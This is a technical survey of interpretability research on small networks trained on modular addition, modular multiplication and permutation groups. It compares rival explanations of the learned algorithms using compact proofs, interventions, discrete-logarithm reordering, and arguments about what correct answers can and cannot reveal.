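Such a proof has two parts: a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, call the program a verifier and require its result to be valid even when the explanation supplied to it is false. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it incorrect.

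The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes the most computation. A program that always returns zero needs almost no computation, but its guarantee is worthless. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

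Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Confirming that figure by running all 16.8 million inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A proof that used much more of the explanation took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. Among proofs of equal length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

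### The bound for modular addition

At p = 59, the hidden layer has 512 neurons with 128 inputs each, so trying all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications. Yip and colleagues aimed for a bound they could compute in time proportional to the number of weights, and there are about 66,000 weights between the inputs and the neurons.

Each neuron gets a strip of the φ-axis whose width reflects the size of its weights. Across the strip, the neuron's single sampled value replaces the whole curve, which for the absolute-value half of ReLU is |cos(u + φ)|·cos(wc + 2φ). This curve never changes by more than 2 per radian, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance x from the neuron's phase the sampled value is off by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum errors over all the strips gives a bound that does not depend on a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons covers every pair (a, b) and every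 candidate c. A second term allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

The table gives the measured errors and the bounds for the main network, both as a share of the integral's average size. A bound below 1 does better than assuming the layer outputs zero.

| Frequency | Measured error, all inputs tried | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
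| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

So the bounds are informative but 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. They also leave out the linear half of ReLU, the constant offsets and the skip connections, and Yip and colleagues list a bound on the complete logits as future work. Unlike the proofs of Gross and colleagues, the bounds therefore don't guarantee that the network answers any particular share of sums correctly.

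The pattern held for many of the other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and Yip and colleagues computed errors only for these networks. They had 358 frequency groups, and in 295 of these (82%) the sum was within 0.1 of the integral on every measure. For those groups the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for assuming no output (these figures are not divided by the average size). This is good evidence that numerical integration is common in networks of this design, but the other third of the networks remains largely unexamined.

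### Secondary frequencies

The integral predicts Pizza logits, but the networks' logits looked more like the Clock's. In the main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula 86%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution from the absolute-value half of ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

The difference comes from a weaker wave inside the neurons. In about 84% of neurons across the seeds, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one. Neurons with main frequency 12 also contained some of frequency 24, for example. If the main wave has phase φ, the secondary one has a phase of about 2φ + π, and its part of the preactivation is proportional to

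½(cos(2wa + 2φ + π) + cos(2wb + 2φ + π)) = −cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)

This wave already contains the full angle w(a+b), so it needs no doubling and can pass through the linear half of ReLU. Summed over the phases with the usual output weights, it contributes a multiple of −cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c)), the formula that Zhong and colleagues found for their accompanying circles. Together, the two waves give a score of approximately

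(|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − r·cos(w(a−b)))·cos(w(a+b−c))

where r is the relative strength of the secondary contribution. With r = 0.37, the Clock formula would explain 98.5% of the variance in this score and the Pizza formula 86.4%, very close to the measured values. The factor in brackets then lies between 0.37 and 0.71, whereas the Pizza's ranges from 0 to 1. For 46 + 20 at frequency 17, which the Pizza handles badly, it rises from 0.03 to 0.40.

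The secondary waves matter more here than the accompanying circles did in Model A. That fits Zhong and colleagues' guess that weight decay shrinks them, since Yip and colleagues set weight decay to 0.01 instead of 2, but nobody seems to have varied weight decay alone. The 99% fit of the Pizza formula to Model A came from single circles without their accompanying circles, so it doesn't show how closely the whole network's logits follow the formula.

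These networks don't fit neatly into either category. Their logits depend on a and b only through the sum of the embeddings, so gradient symmetricity would rule out the Clock. Yet the Clock formula describes their logits better than the Pizza formula does. "Clock" can mean a way of multiplying embeddings or a pattern in the logits, and a network can have the pattern without the multiplication. Networks whose attention cannot multiply embeddings reach a 98% fit, so the 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues obtained in a transformer with ordinary attention is no evidence that its attention multiplied them.

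### Does a loose bound count against an explanation?

One could object that an explanation may be correct even if no one can prove a tight bound from it. For example, we understand the five-neuron sum completely, and its error is never more than 11% of the integral's largest value. But the strip method, applied to the sum's absolute-value half, allows an error of about 2.0. The integral itself never exceeds 1.33, so this bound guarantees nothing.

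The reply is that a loose bound shows that the explanation has left something out. Gross and colleagues found that the parts of their proofs they could not shorten seemed to correspond to parts of the network they did not understand. Yip and colleagues say much the same of their own bound. The errors partly cancel when one strip is too wide and a neighbouring strip is too narrow, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to compute that cancellation efficiently.

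This reply works only if there is something left to understand. Gross and colleagues also describe small errors with no apparent structure. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound became orders of magnitude larger than the true error and guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, a bound can remain loose even when the explanation has captured all the structure.

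For modular addition, much of the slack in the error bound probably comes from the method of proof. The error in the absolute-value half depends only on averages of cos(nφ) and sin(nφ), weighted by the size of each neuron, and the importance of these averages falls roughly as 1/n². Computing the first few dozen averages takes a few dozen passes over the neurons, and a simple bound covers the rest. The resulting error bound would still take linear time to compute and should be much closer to the measured errors, without any new idea about how the network works.

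A tight bound that takes little computation is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is hard to interpret until its cause is known. At p = 59, we can determine what the hidden layer outputs by trying all 3,481 pairs. The derivation is still useful because it explains why the output phases are double the input phases and how a layer that receives only sums can produce scores like the Clock's.

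## Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers have also given conflicting explanations of similar networks trained on tasks other than modular addition. In 2023 and 2024, two groups trained networks of the same design to combine permutations, examined the same kinds of weights and described different algorithms. For modular multiplication, two studies from 2024 found no simple pattern in the weights, but a 2026 paper found one by reordering the numbers. In both cases, most of the earlier measurements held up, but the later work interpreted them differently.

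### Permutations and their matrices

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects. Three objects have six permutations: one leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two move all three in a cycle. Carrying out one permutation and then another gives a permutation too. Here, ab means a followed by b. Suppose a swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and b swaps those in places 2 and 3. Then ab moves the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 3 to place 2, and the one in place 2 to place 1. Order matters, because ba moves the object in place 1 to place 2 instead.

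The permutations of a fixed number of objects form a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. S₃ is the group of permutations of three objects, and S₅ is the group for five objects, which has 120 members. Addition modulo p also forms a group, but the order in which one adds the numbers makes no difference.

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. The simplest useful one for permutations is the sign, a single number that is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. S₃ also has a representation that comes from geometry. If the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes it. With corner 1 at (−0.5, 0.866), corner 2 at (−0.5, −0.866) and corner 3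 at (1, 0), the matrices are as follows, where a semicolon starts a new row:

ρ(a) = [1, 0; 0, −1]

ρ(b) = [−0.5, −0.866; −0.866, 0.5]

ρ(a)ρ(b) = [−0.5, −0.866; 0.866, −0.5]

Writing corner 1 as a row and multiplying it by the last matrix gives (1, 0), which is corner 3, as it should be for ab.

The sign and the triangle representation are irreducible, which means they don't split into smaller representations. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations. For modular addition they are the frequencies, since frequency k represents the number x as a rotation by the angle wx.

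### Multiplying matrices and taking the trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(ab), and gives candidate c the score

trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

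In the triangle representation, the right answer scores 2. When the right answer is a cycle, as in the example, the other cycle and the permutation that changes nothing each score −1, and the three swaps score 0. Adding the sign's score raises the right answer to 3 and the two answers at −1 to 0, and lowers the swaps to −1, so the margin over the next-best answer grows from 2 to 3. For modular addition, the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

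Chughtai and colleagues' main network had separate embeddings for the two permutations, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs in S₅ and found the following:

- The traces for the sign and for a four-dimensional representation called the standard one together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only these two traces as logits lowered the loss by 70%.
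- The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4×4 matrices.
- Of the hidden neurons, 119 worked with the standard representation, 7 with the sign, and 2 never activated.
- Removing the part of the hidden layer that depends on ab through the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of blind guessing.

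These results show clearly which representations the network used, but it is less certain whether its hidden layer multiplies matrices. Terms in ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, compared with 76.7% for separate terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b). Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer with almost no error, but they had first projected the activations onto functions made from the entries of those matrices. That projection leaves only mixtures of the entries, however the neurons produced them, and with enough different mixtures one can always solve for the entries.

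Chughtai and colleagues then examined seven groups, including S₅, S₆ and addition modulo 113, training this design and a transformer from four seeds each on every group. The general pattern held in every case, but the networks varied in which representations they used. Of 50 networks trained on S₅ from different seeds, most used two representations and some used more. They concluded that networks learn algorithms from the same family, but which ones they learn varies.

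They were puzzled that networks learned S₅'s second four-dimensional representation, the standard one multiplied by the sign, much less often than the standard one. Both have matrices of the same size, and they reckoned that the second offers better performance for the same total weight.

### Detecting cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this design, training 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, but came to a different conclusion. They split each neuron's preactivation into a left part, which depends on a, and a right part, which depends on b. One left part they plotted took only a few distinct values, each shared by all the permutations in one coset of a subgroup.

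The 24 permutations in S₅ that keep the first object in place form a subgroup. Its cosets group all 120 permutations by where they send that object. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one that best fitted each neuron. They measured the fit by adding up the variance within each coset and dividing by the neuron's total variance. The ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below one millionth for most of those.

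Their worked case is a neuron that helps to detect whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left part, if a moves object 1 to place k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right part, if b moves the object in place k to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If a moves object 1 to place 2 and b moves the object in place 2 to place 5, the parts are 2 and −2, which cancel. They cancel exactly when ab moves object 1 to place 5. If b instead moves the object in place 4 to place 5, the sum is 4 and the neuron activates. Its output weights then favour candidates that do not move object 1 to place 5.

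A single neuron of this kind is unreliable, because ReLU also turns negative sums into 0. The neuron is off for 60% of all pairs, and ab moves object 1 to place 5 in only a third of those. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is on when the sum is negative, so the two together compute the absolute value of the sum. There are 25 conditions of the form "i goes to j", and which of them hold determines the permutation. Networks also used other subgroups, and every network had at least two neurons for the sign of the permutation.

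To check that these neurons account for the networks' accuracy, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron whose best score was 1 or higher. Accuracy didn't change in 126 of the 128 networks for S₅ and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

They found no evidence that the embeddings store matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also offered an explanation for why the logits match the traces. A network that checks where each object goes is in effect counting the objects that ab and c send to the same place. In the standard representation, the trace equals that count minus one, so both accounts predict the same pattern and a fit to the logits isn't evidence for one over the other.

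### Interventions that both kinds of network pass

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account's predictions by changing the networks, and all the predictions held. Swapping the two embeddings should ruin the answers, because the left and right parts sort permutations by different cosets. Reversing the sign of one part should also ruin them, because the parts would no longer cancel, but reversing both should be harmless. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron would then detect its condition alone. Noise that pushes preactivations up should do more damage than noise that pushes them down, because a neuron at zero has to stay off.

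They regarded the improvement with absolute values as a strange property that the matrix account does not predict. Wu and colleagues tested this by repeating the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0. A network therefore cannot sort the group's members by exact cosets, although approximate cosets are still possible.

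| Intervention | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with mean +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
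| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The losses modulo 53 start higher because Wu and colleagues trained these networks for fewer steps, but each intervention had the same kind of effect. Swapping the embeddings hurt performance even though a + b = b + a, because the network had learned its two embeddings separately.

The effect of the absolute value has a simple explanation without cosets. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel across neurons, as in He and colleagues' network. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles every logit, which lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

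So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but they give it little support. Stander and colleagues designed them carefully around their own circuit but did not include a comparison with networks that could not be running that circuit.

### What both accounts left out

The neuron that Stander and colleagues work through also fits the matrix account. The permutation a can be written as a 5×5 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j whenever a moves object i to place j. The first row shows where object 1 goes, and multiplying it by the column of values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 gives the neuron's left part. The left part is therefore a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Because the five values add up to zero, this sum uses only the standard representation.

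In every network Wu and colleagues examined, each neuron used entries from one representation and was constant on the cosets of a subgroup. They proved that a function has both properties exactly when it comes from a set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. They call such a set a ρ-set. The three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for S₃, and a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions is one for S₅.

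Neither earlier account explains how the neurons combine. The matrix account leaves open how ReLU could multiply matrices. The coset account allows many sets of values that cancel when they should, and does not specify which of these the network learns or how large the output weights are. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has neurons for every pair of vectors u and v in the ρ-set, and all of them take their values from one fixed direction r.

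The triangle gives an example with nine neurons. Here r is chosen so that corners 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1 along it. The neuron for corners u and v receives the value of the corner that a moves u to, minus the value of the corner that b moves to v. Its output weight for candidate c is −1 if c moves u to v and +½ otherwise.

For the earlier a and b, the neuron for u = 2 and v = 3 receives 1 − 0 = 1, because a moves corner 2 to corner 1, which has the value 1, and b moves corner 2, which has the value 0, to corner 3. The neuron activates, which lowers the score of every candidate that moves 2 to 3 and raises the rest. This is correct because ab moves 2 to 1. The neuron for u = 1 and v = 3 receives 0 − 0 and stays off, because ab does move 1 to 3.

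Neurons whose condition ab satisfies always receive zero, so they never count against the right answer. Every wrong candidate satisfies the condition of at least one active neuron and loses points for it. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the other two accounts:

| Candidate | Trace | Objects moved as in ab | Score from the nine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
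| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| No change | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The other cycle | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The trace explains 80% of the variance in the nine neurons' scores, although no neuron multiplies matrices and the scores are not traces. A good fit like the 84.8% for S₅ therefore does not rule out this circuit. The right answer leads by 1.5 for every pair, because each score depends only on how c differs from ab. In this respect the circuit resembles the Clock more than the Pizza, whose margin varies from pair to pair.

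The account also explains much of the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation but 10 for the version multiplied by the sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 of the 128 available neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, and none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned it. Neuron count doesn't fully explain which representations the networks learned, though. One of the five-dimensional representations needs only 36 neurons, yet they learned it about as rarely as the four-dimensional one that needs 100.

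### Comparing the explanations by proof

Wu and colleagues turned the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy. Each proof uses a program that builds an idealised network following the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, the program computes how far the right answer's logit is above the next highest in the idealised network. It also calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right, and the share of pairs that pass this test is the guaranteed accuracy.

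Running a network on all pairs takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size, while the two programs based on explanations take time proportional to its square. Part of the ρ-set program's saving comes from the constant margin, since one run of the idealised network gives the margin for every pair.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks on S₅ | Average time |
|---|---|---|
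| Trying all pairs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not follow the account. In some, the direction r differed from neuron to neuron, and these networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, as if training had got stuck at a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. For the remaining 55 networks, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. The account fitted networks trained on other groups less often, and failed for 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects.

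The coset account could still be true despite its proof's 0%, since networks that follow the ρ-set account also sort permutations by cosets. The coset proof fails because it has to assume the worst about everything the account leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues concede that their version may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They built no separate proof from the matrix account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box and so offers no obvious shortcut. The comparison therefore measures how much of the computation an explanation specifies. The 0.75 seconds excludes the search for the ρ-sets, which Wu and colleagues ran several times per network, keeping the version with the best guarantee.

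All 100 networks had both properties reported in the earlier papers, so all of them would have passed checks on single neurons. Only the failed guarantees from the attempted proof showed that nearly half the networks combined their neurons in some other way.

### Multiplication in a different order

For modular multiplication, the question was whether the network had learned anything simple. *The Discrete-Log Clock* summarises two studies from 2024. Doshi and colleagues derived weights that solve the task and contain every frequency, and Furuta and colleagues found that trained transformers also contain every frequency, with none standing out. Multiplication therefore seemed to need a different, messier algorithm than addition.

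Both studies had looked for waves along the usual order 1, 2, 3 and so on. For multiplication, another order is more natural. With p = 7, the powers of 3 run through all the non-zero numbers before they repeat:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent that belongs to a number is its discrete logarithm. The logarithm of 4 is 4, for example, and that of 5 is 5. To multiply 4 by 5, add the logarithms to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and look up exponent 3 to find 6. That is right, since 4 × 5 = 20 = 14 + 6. When the rows and columns follow the order of the logarithms, the multiplication table becomes

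| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **6** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each row is the one above it shifted by one place, exactly as in the table for addition modulo 6.

A wave can be regular when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms but look irregular in the usual order. The cosine that completes one cycle along the logarithms has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 for the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. For 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 its values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, and reproducing them takes a mixture of frequencies. By an old result in number theory about Gauss sums, if a cosine and sine share one frequency along the logarithms, the pair contains every non-zero frequency modulo p in equal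 strength along the usual order. A network with a few clean circles of logarithms would therefore show a flat spectrum in the usual order.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* tested this with a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the products of non-zero numbers modulo 113, using the same settings as Nanda and colleagues. The network grokked between passes 9,000 and 14,000.

| Measurement | Usual order | Order of the logarithms |
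|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum (0 if all frequencies are equally strong) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. The logarithms are taken modulo 112, which is not prime, so some frequencies have exact cosets. Frequency 56, for instance, only separates numbers with even logarithms from those with odd ones. Frequency 47 is the only one of the four that gives every number its own place on the circle.

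The task fixes the order in advance, so this result is unlikely to come from trying many orders until one made the network look simple. The only choice is which number's powers to use, and changing it only renames the frequencies. The result is also expected, because for the network this task is the same as addition modulo 112 with the symbols renamed. If similar transformers learn a few frequencies for addition, they should learn a few here too. The pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven frequencies each, and in about 80% of the seeds tried at p = 113.

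The paper's evidence is not enough to justify the name "Clock". The paper reports no ablations, so it shows which waves the weights contain but doesn't test whether the answers depend on them. They probably do, given what Nanda and colleagues found for addition, and removing the four frequencies from the logits would be an easy way to check. The paper also derives the Clock's formula for the scores without reporting how well it fits the measured logits, and it doesn't apply either of the measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to tell a Clock from a Pizza. The evidence for the order of the logarithms is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of adding them.

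### Which tests separated the rivals

For permutations, most of the evidence could not decide between the two explanations because both predicted the same results. Traces and counts of matching objects give the same scores up to a constant. The ablations didn't help either, because both explanations involve largely the same neurons, and removing the rest leaves a working network in either case.

The values within single neurons were more informative. An arbitrary mixture of matrix entries could take a different value for each of the 120 permutations in S₅, so the matrix account gives no reason to expect a neuron to take only five values. Stander and colleagues also found that output weights had an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons for the same coset, but about zero between neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, such as the subgroup that fixes object 1 and the one that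 fixes object 2. The network therefore treats a condition such as "1 goes to 5" as a unit, which the matrix account doesn't predict. The ρ-set account does, since neurons for the same u and v have the same output weights up to scale. For different pairs in the standard representation, the correlations it predicts average about −0.04.

For multiplication, the order of the numbers mattered more than the choice of test. Fourier analysis with the numbers in their usual order could not have revealed that a network arranged them on a few circles by their discrete logarithms, however clean those circles were. Once the numbers were sorted by logarithm, the same analysis of the same weights revealed the circles.

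## What correct answers reveal about the algorithm

At p = 59, there are 3,481 pairs of numbers a network can be asked to add. A lookup table, a program that adds and takes the remainder, a Clock and a Pizza all answer every pair correctly. Someone who initially thinks a network is twice as likely to be a Clock as a Pizza should therefore still think it is exactly twice as likely after seeing all 3,481 correct answers. Timing the answers doesn't distinguish the two either, because the network performs the same operations for every pair.

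The usual test for a lookup table, an input it doesn't contain, is unavailable here because a one-hot input at p = 59 has only 59 positions. Adding a 60th would require new weights that training had never adjusted, so a wrong answer there would not be evidence about the method. If a network received numbers as quantities instead, larger numbers would expose a lookup table but would not distinguish the Clock from the intended algorithm, because 60 has the same angle as 1 and the Clock would also handle it correctly.

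He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this argument in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. If a test wrongly accepts a claim about a mechanism at most 5% of the time, and some mechanism for which the claim is false produces exactly the same data as one for which it is true, then the test also accepts the claim at most 5% of the time when it is true. More data doesn't help, because the test's result depends only on the data, which are the same in both cases.

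One example uses parity, which is addition modulo 2. One network has four noisy units that each receive input from the other three, while another passes a signal along a chain. Two steps after the input, both networks give each output with exactly the same probability, so they cannot be distinguished by their outputs at that step, however many trials are run. Reading one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials, and reading all four units gives the same odds after about four.

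### What held-out answers add

Correct answers are more informative when we know which pairs the network trained on. If it trained on 80% of the addition table for p = 59, about 696 pairs were held out. A network that had memorised its training pairs and guessed the rest would get about 12 of these right. If it had also learned that a + b = b + a, it could answer a held-out pair (a, b) whenever it had trained on (b, a), and would get about 79% right. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) therefore also scores its transformers on held-out pairs (a, b) for which (b, a) is not in the training set. Full accuracy on those pairs rules out both kinds of memorising, but it doesn't show which general method the network uses.

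Correct answers show only that training succeeded, so inferring a particular algorithm from them requires assumptions about what training favours. For example, if training favours periodic weights and constant attention makes the Clock algorithm hard to learn, then a network with constant attention probably uses the Pizza algorithm. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on theory and on networks whose internals researchers have already studied, so it is reliable only to the extent that the new network resembles those. Zhong and colleagues' widest transformer, for instance, had ordinary attention and still used the Pizza algorithm.

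We can learn more about a network's algorithm if it sometimes makes mistakes than if it is always right. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the wrong answers that score closest to the right one are off by 20, so frequent errors of that size would be a clue to the frequencies. If the errors also clustered at certain values of a − b, that would be evidence for the Pizza algorithm.

For the same reason, two networks with equal accuracy below 100% can give different answers. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in a pair started from the same weights, learned two groups of digits in opposite orders, and then trained on identical data. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, but they disagreed on about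 3% of the images.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

The table goes from answers to evidence that needs more access to the network.

| Evidence | Behaviour or inside? | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Behaviour | Correct networks from incorrect ones and, if the training pairs are known, general methods from memorising | Which general method the network uses |
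| Logits | Behaviour, if the system reports them | Scores that depend on a − b from scores that don't | Which circuit produces the scores |
| Errors after damage | The errors are behaviour, but causing the damage usually needs access to the inside | Separately stored answers from answers that share the same waves | Which step the damage disrupted |
| Gradients | Inside | Networks that only add the two embeddings from those that treat them differently | Whether the difference comes from multiplication or from unequal phases |
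| Activations | Inside | Periodic neurons from irregular ones, and waves in a and b from waves in a + b | Whether the answers depend on them |
| Interventions on activations or weights | Inside | Parts that the answers depend on from parts that they don't | Rival explanations that predict the same effects |

Two questions are enough to tell an idealised Clock from an idealised Pizza by their logits. With the same three frequencies, the Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 3 for both 20 + 20 and 46 + 20, while the Pizza gives it 3 for the first sum and 0.90 for the second. If a network samples its answers from its output probabilities, asking the same question many times gradually reveals the differences between its logits. But even the full set of logits doesn't identify the circuit. Yip and colleagues found Clock-like logits in networks whose attention cannot multiply.

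Algorithms that give the same correct answers can behave differently when damaged. Erasing one entry from a lookup table makes one answer wrong. Removing frequency 17 from the idealised Clock causes no errors, but it lowers the margin of every sum from 1.064 to 0.144. The same removal in the idealised Pizza leaves a margin of 0.144 for 20 + 20 but only 0.050 for 46 + 20. Adding noise after the removal would cause errors evenly across all input pairs in the Clock, but mostly at certain values of a − b in the Pizza.

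Recording activations is not always enough to tell networks apart either. He, Wu and colleagues consider a parity network with five units, two of which are unobserved. Recordings of the other three, however long, depend only on the product of two numbers that measure the unobserved units' reliability. Two networks with the same product therefore look identical, even if the individual reliabilities differ. Setting one of the unobserved units by hand once is enough to distinguish them.

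He, Wu and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, to track the parity of a string of bits. All 30 answered correctly every time. The researchers then copied the activations of every possible set of the six hidden units from one run into another to find out which units carried the parity. The smallest set that transferred the parity more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In at least one network, this number fell from four to three during training while accuracy stayed at or very near 100%. Because the count depends on the 90% threshold, quite a small change inside the network can alter it.

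### Parts of the algorithm in a network that answers wrongly

Correct answers don't identify the algorithm a network has learned, and a network that gives wrong answers may still have all the parts of a working algorithm. For example, Swaroop trained networks for p = 97 on 30% of the table, with up to 30% of the labels changed at random, and then tried to recover a working algorithm from each one.

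An ideal neuron with the square-wave input weights described earlier receives +1 or −1 from a and +1 or −1 from b. The total is 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU passes on only the 2, so the neuron is active only when both numbers lie in the half of the cycle where their input weights are +1. Its output weights give higher scores to candidates near the sum of its two phases. The learned waves had softer edges.

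To extract the algorithm, Swaroop split each neuron's weights for a, b and c into waves and found the strongest wave in each. He kept only one frequency and three phases per neuron. He then built a new network with square waves as input weights and cosines as output weights, all the same height and with no constant offsets. The table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over 15 seeds.

| Wrong training labels | Network, end of training | Rebuilt network | Network, just after fitting its training pairs | Rebuilt network |
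|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 0.00% | 84.9% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.02% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 67.6% |

Accuracy at the end of training falls sharply for the trained networks as the share of wrong labels grows, but only slightly for the rebuilt ones.

Some of the trained networks did worse than guessing, which would get about 1% right. The addition table probably explains this. Each answer occurs once in every row and once in every column, so with correct labels, the right answer to a held-out pair never appears in training with the same a or the same b. A network that favours answers that appeared in training with either number will tend not to give the right one.

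The 95.8% is the rebuilt network's accuracy, so some of it could come from the rebuilding. When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy was about 1%, so the procedure does not create the algorithm by itself. But the untrained networks described earlier, which had random input phases, scored 98.5% with 256 neurons and square-wave input weights.

The trained network therefore had to provide only the matching frequencies and the relation between the phases. The reconstruction provided clean waves of equal amplitude and removed everything else, including whatever the network had memorised.

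Swaroop then repeated the extraction using each neuron's learned wave heights and offsets instead of equal heights and zero offsets. For networks trained to the end with 30% wrong labels, accuracy barely changed, at 95.1%, so whatever the extraction discarded had probably caused the networks' errors. For networks that had only just fitted correct labels, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 55.2%, so about 30 percentage points of the earlier accuracy had come from using equal heights and zero offsets.

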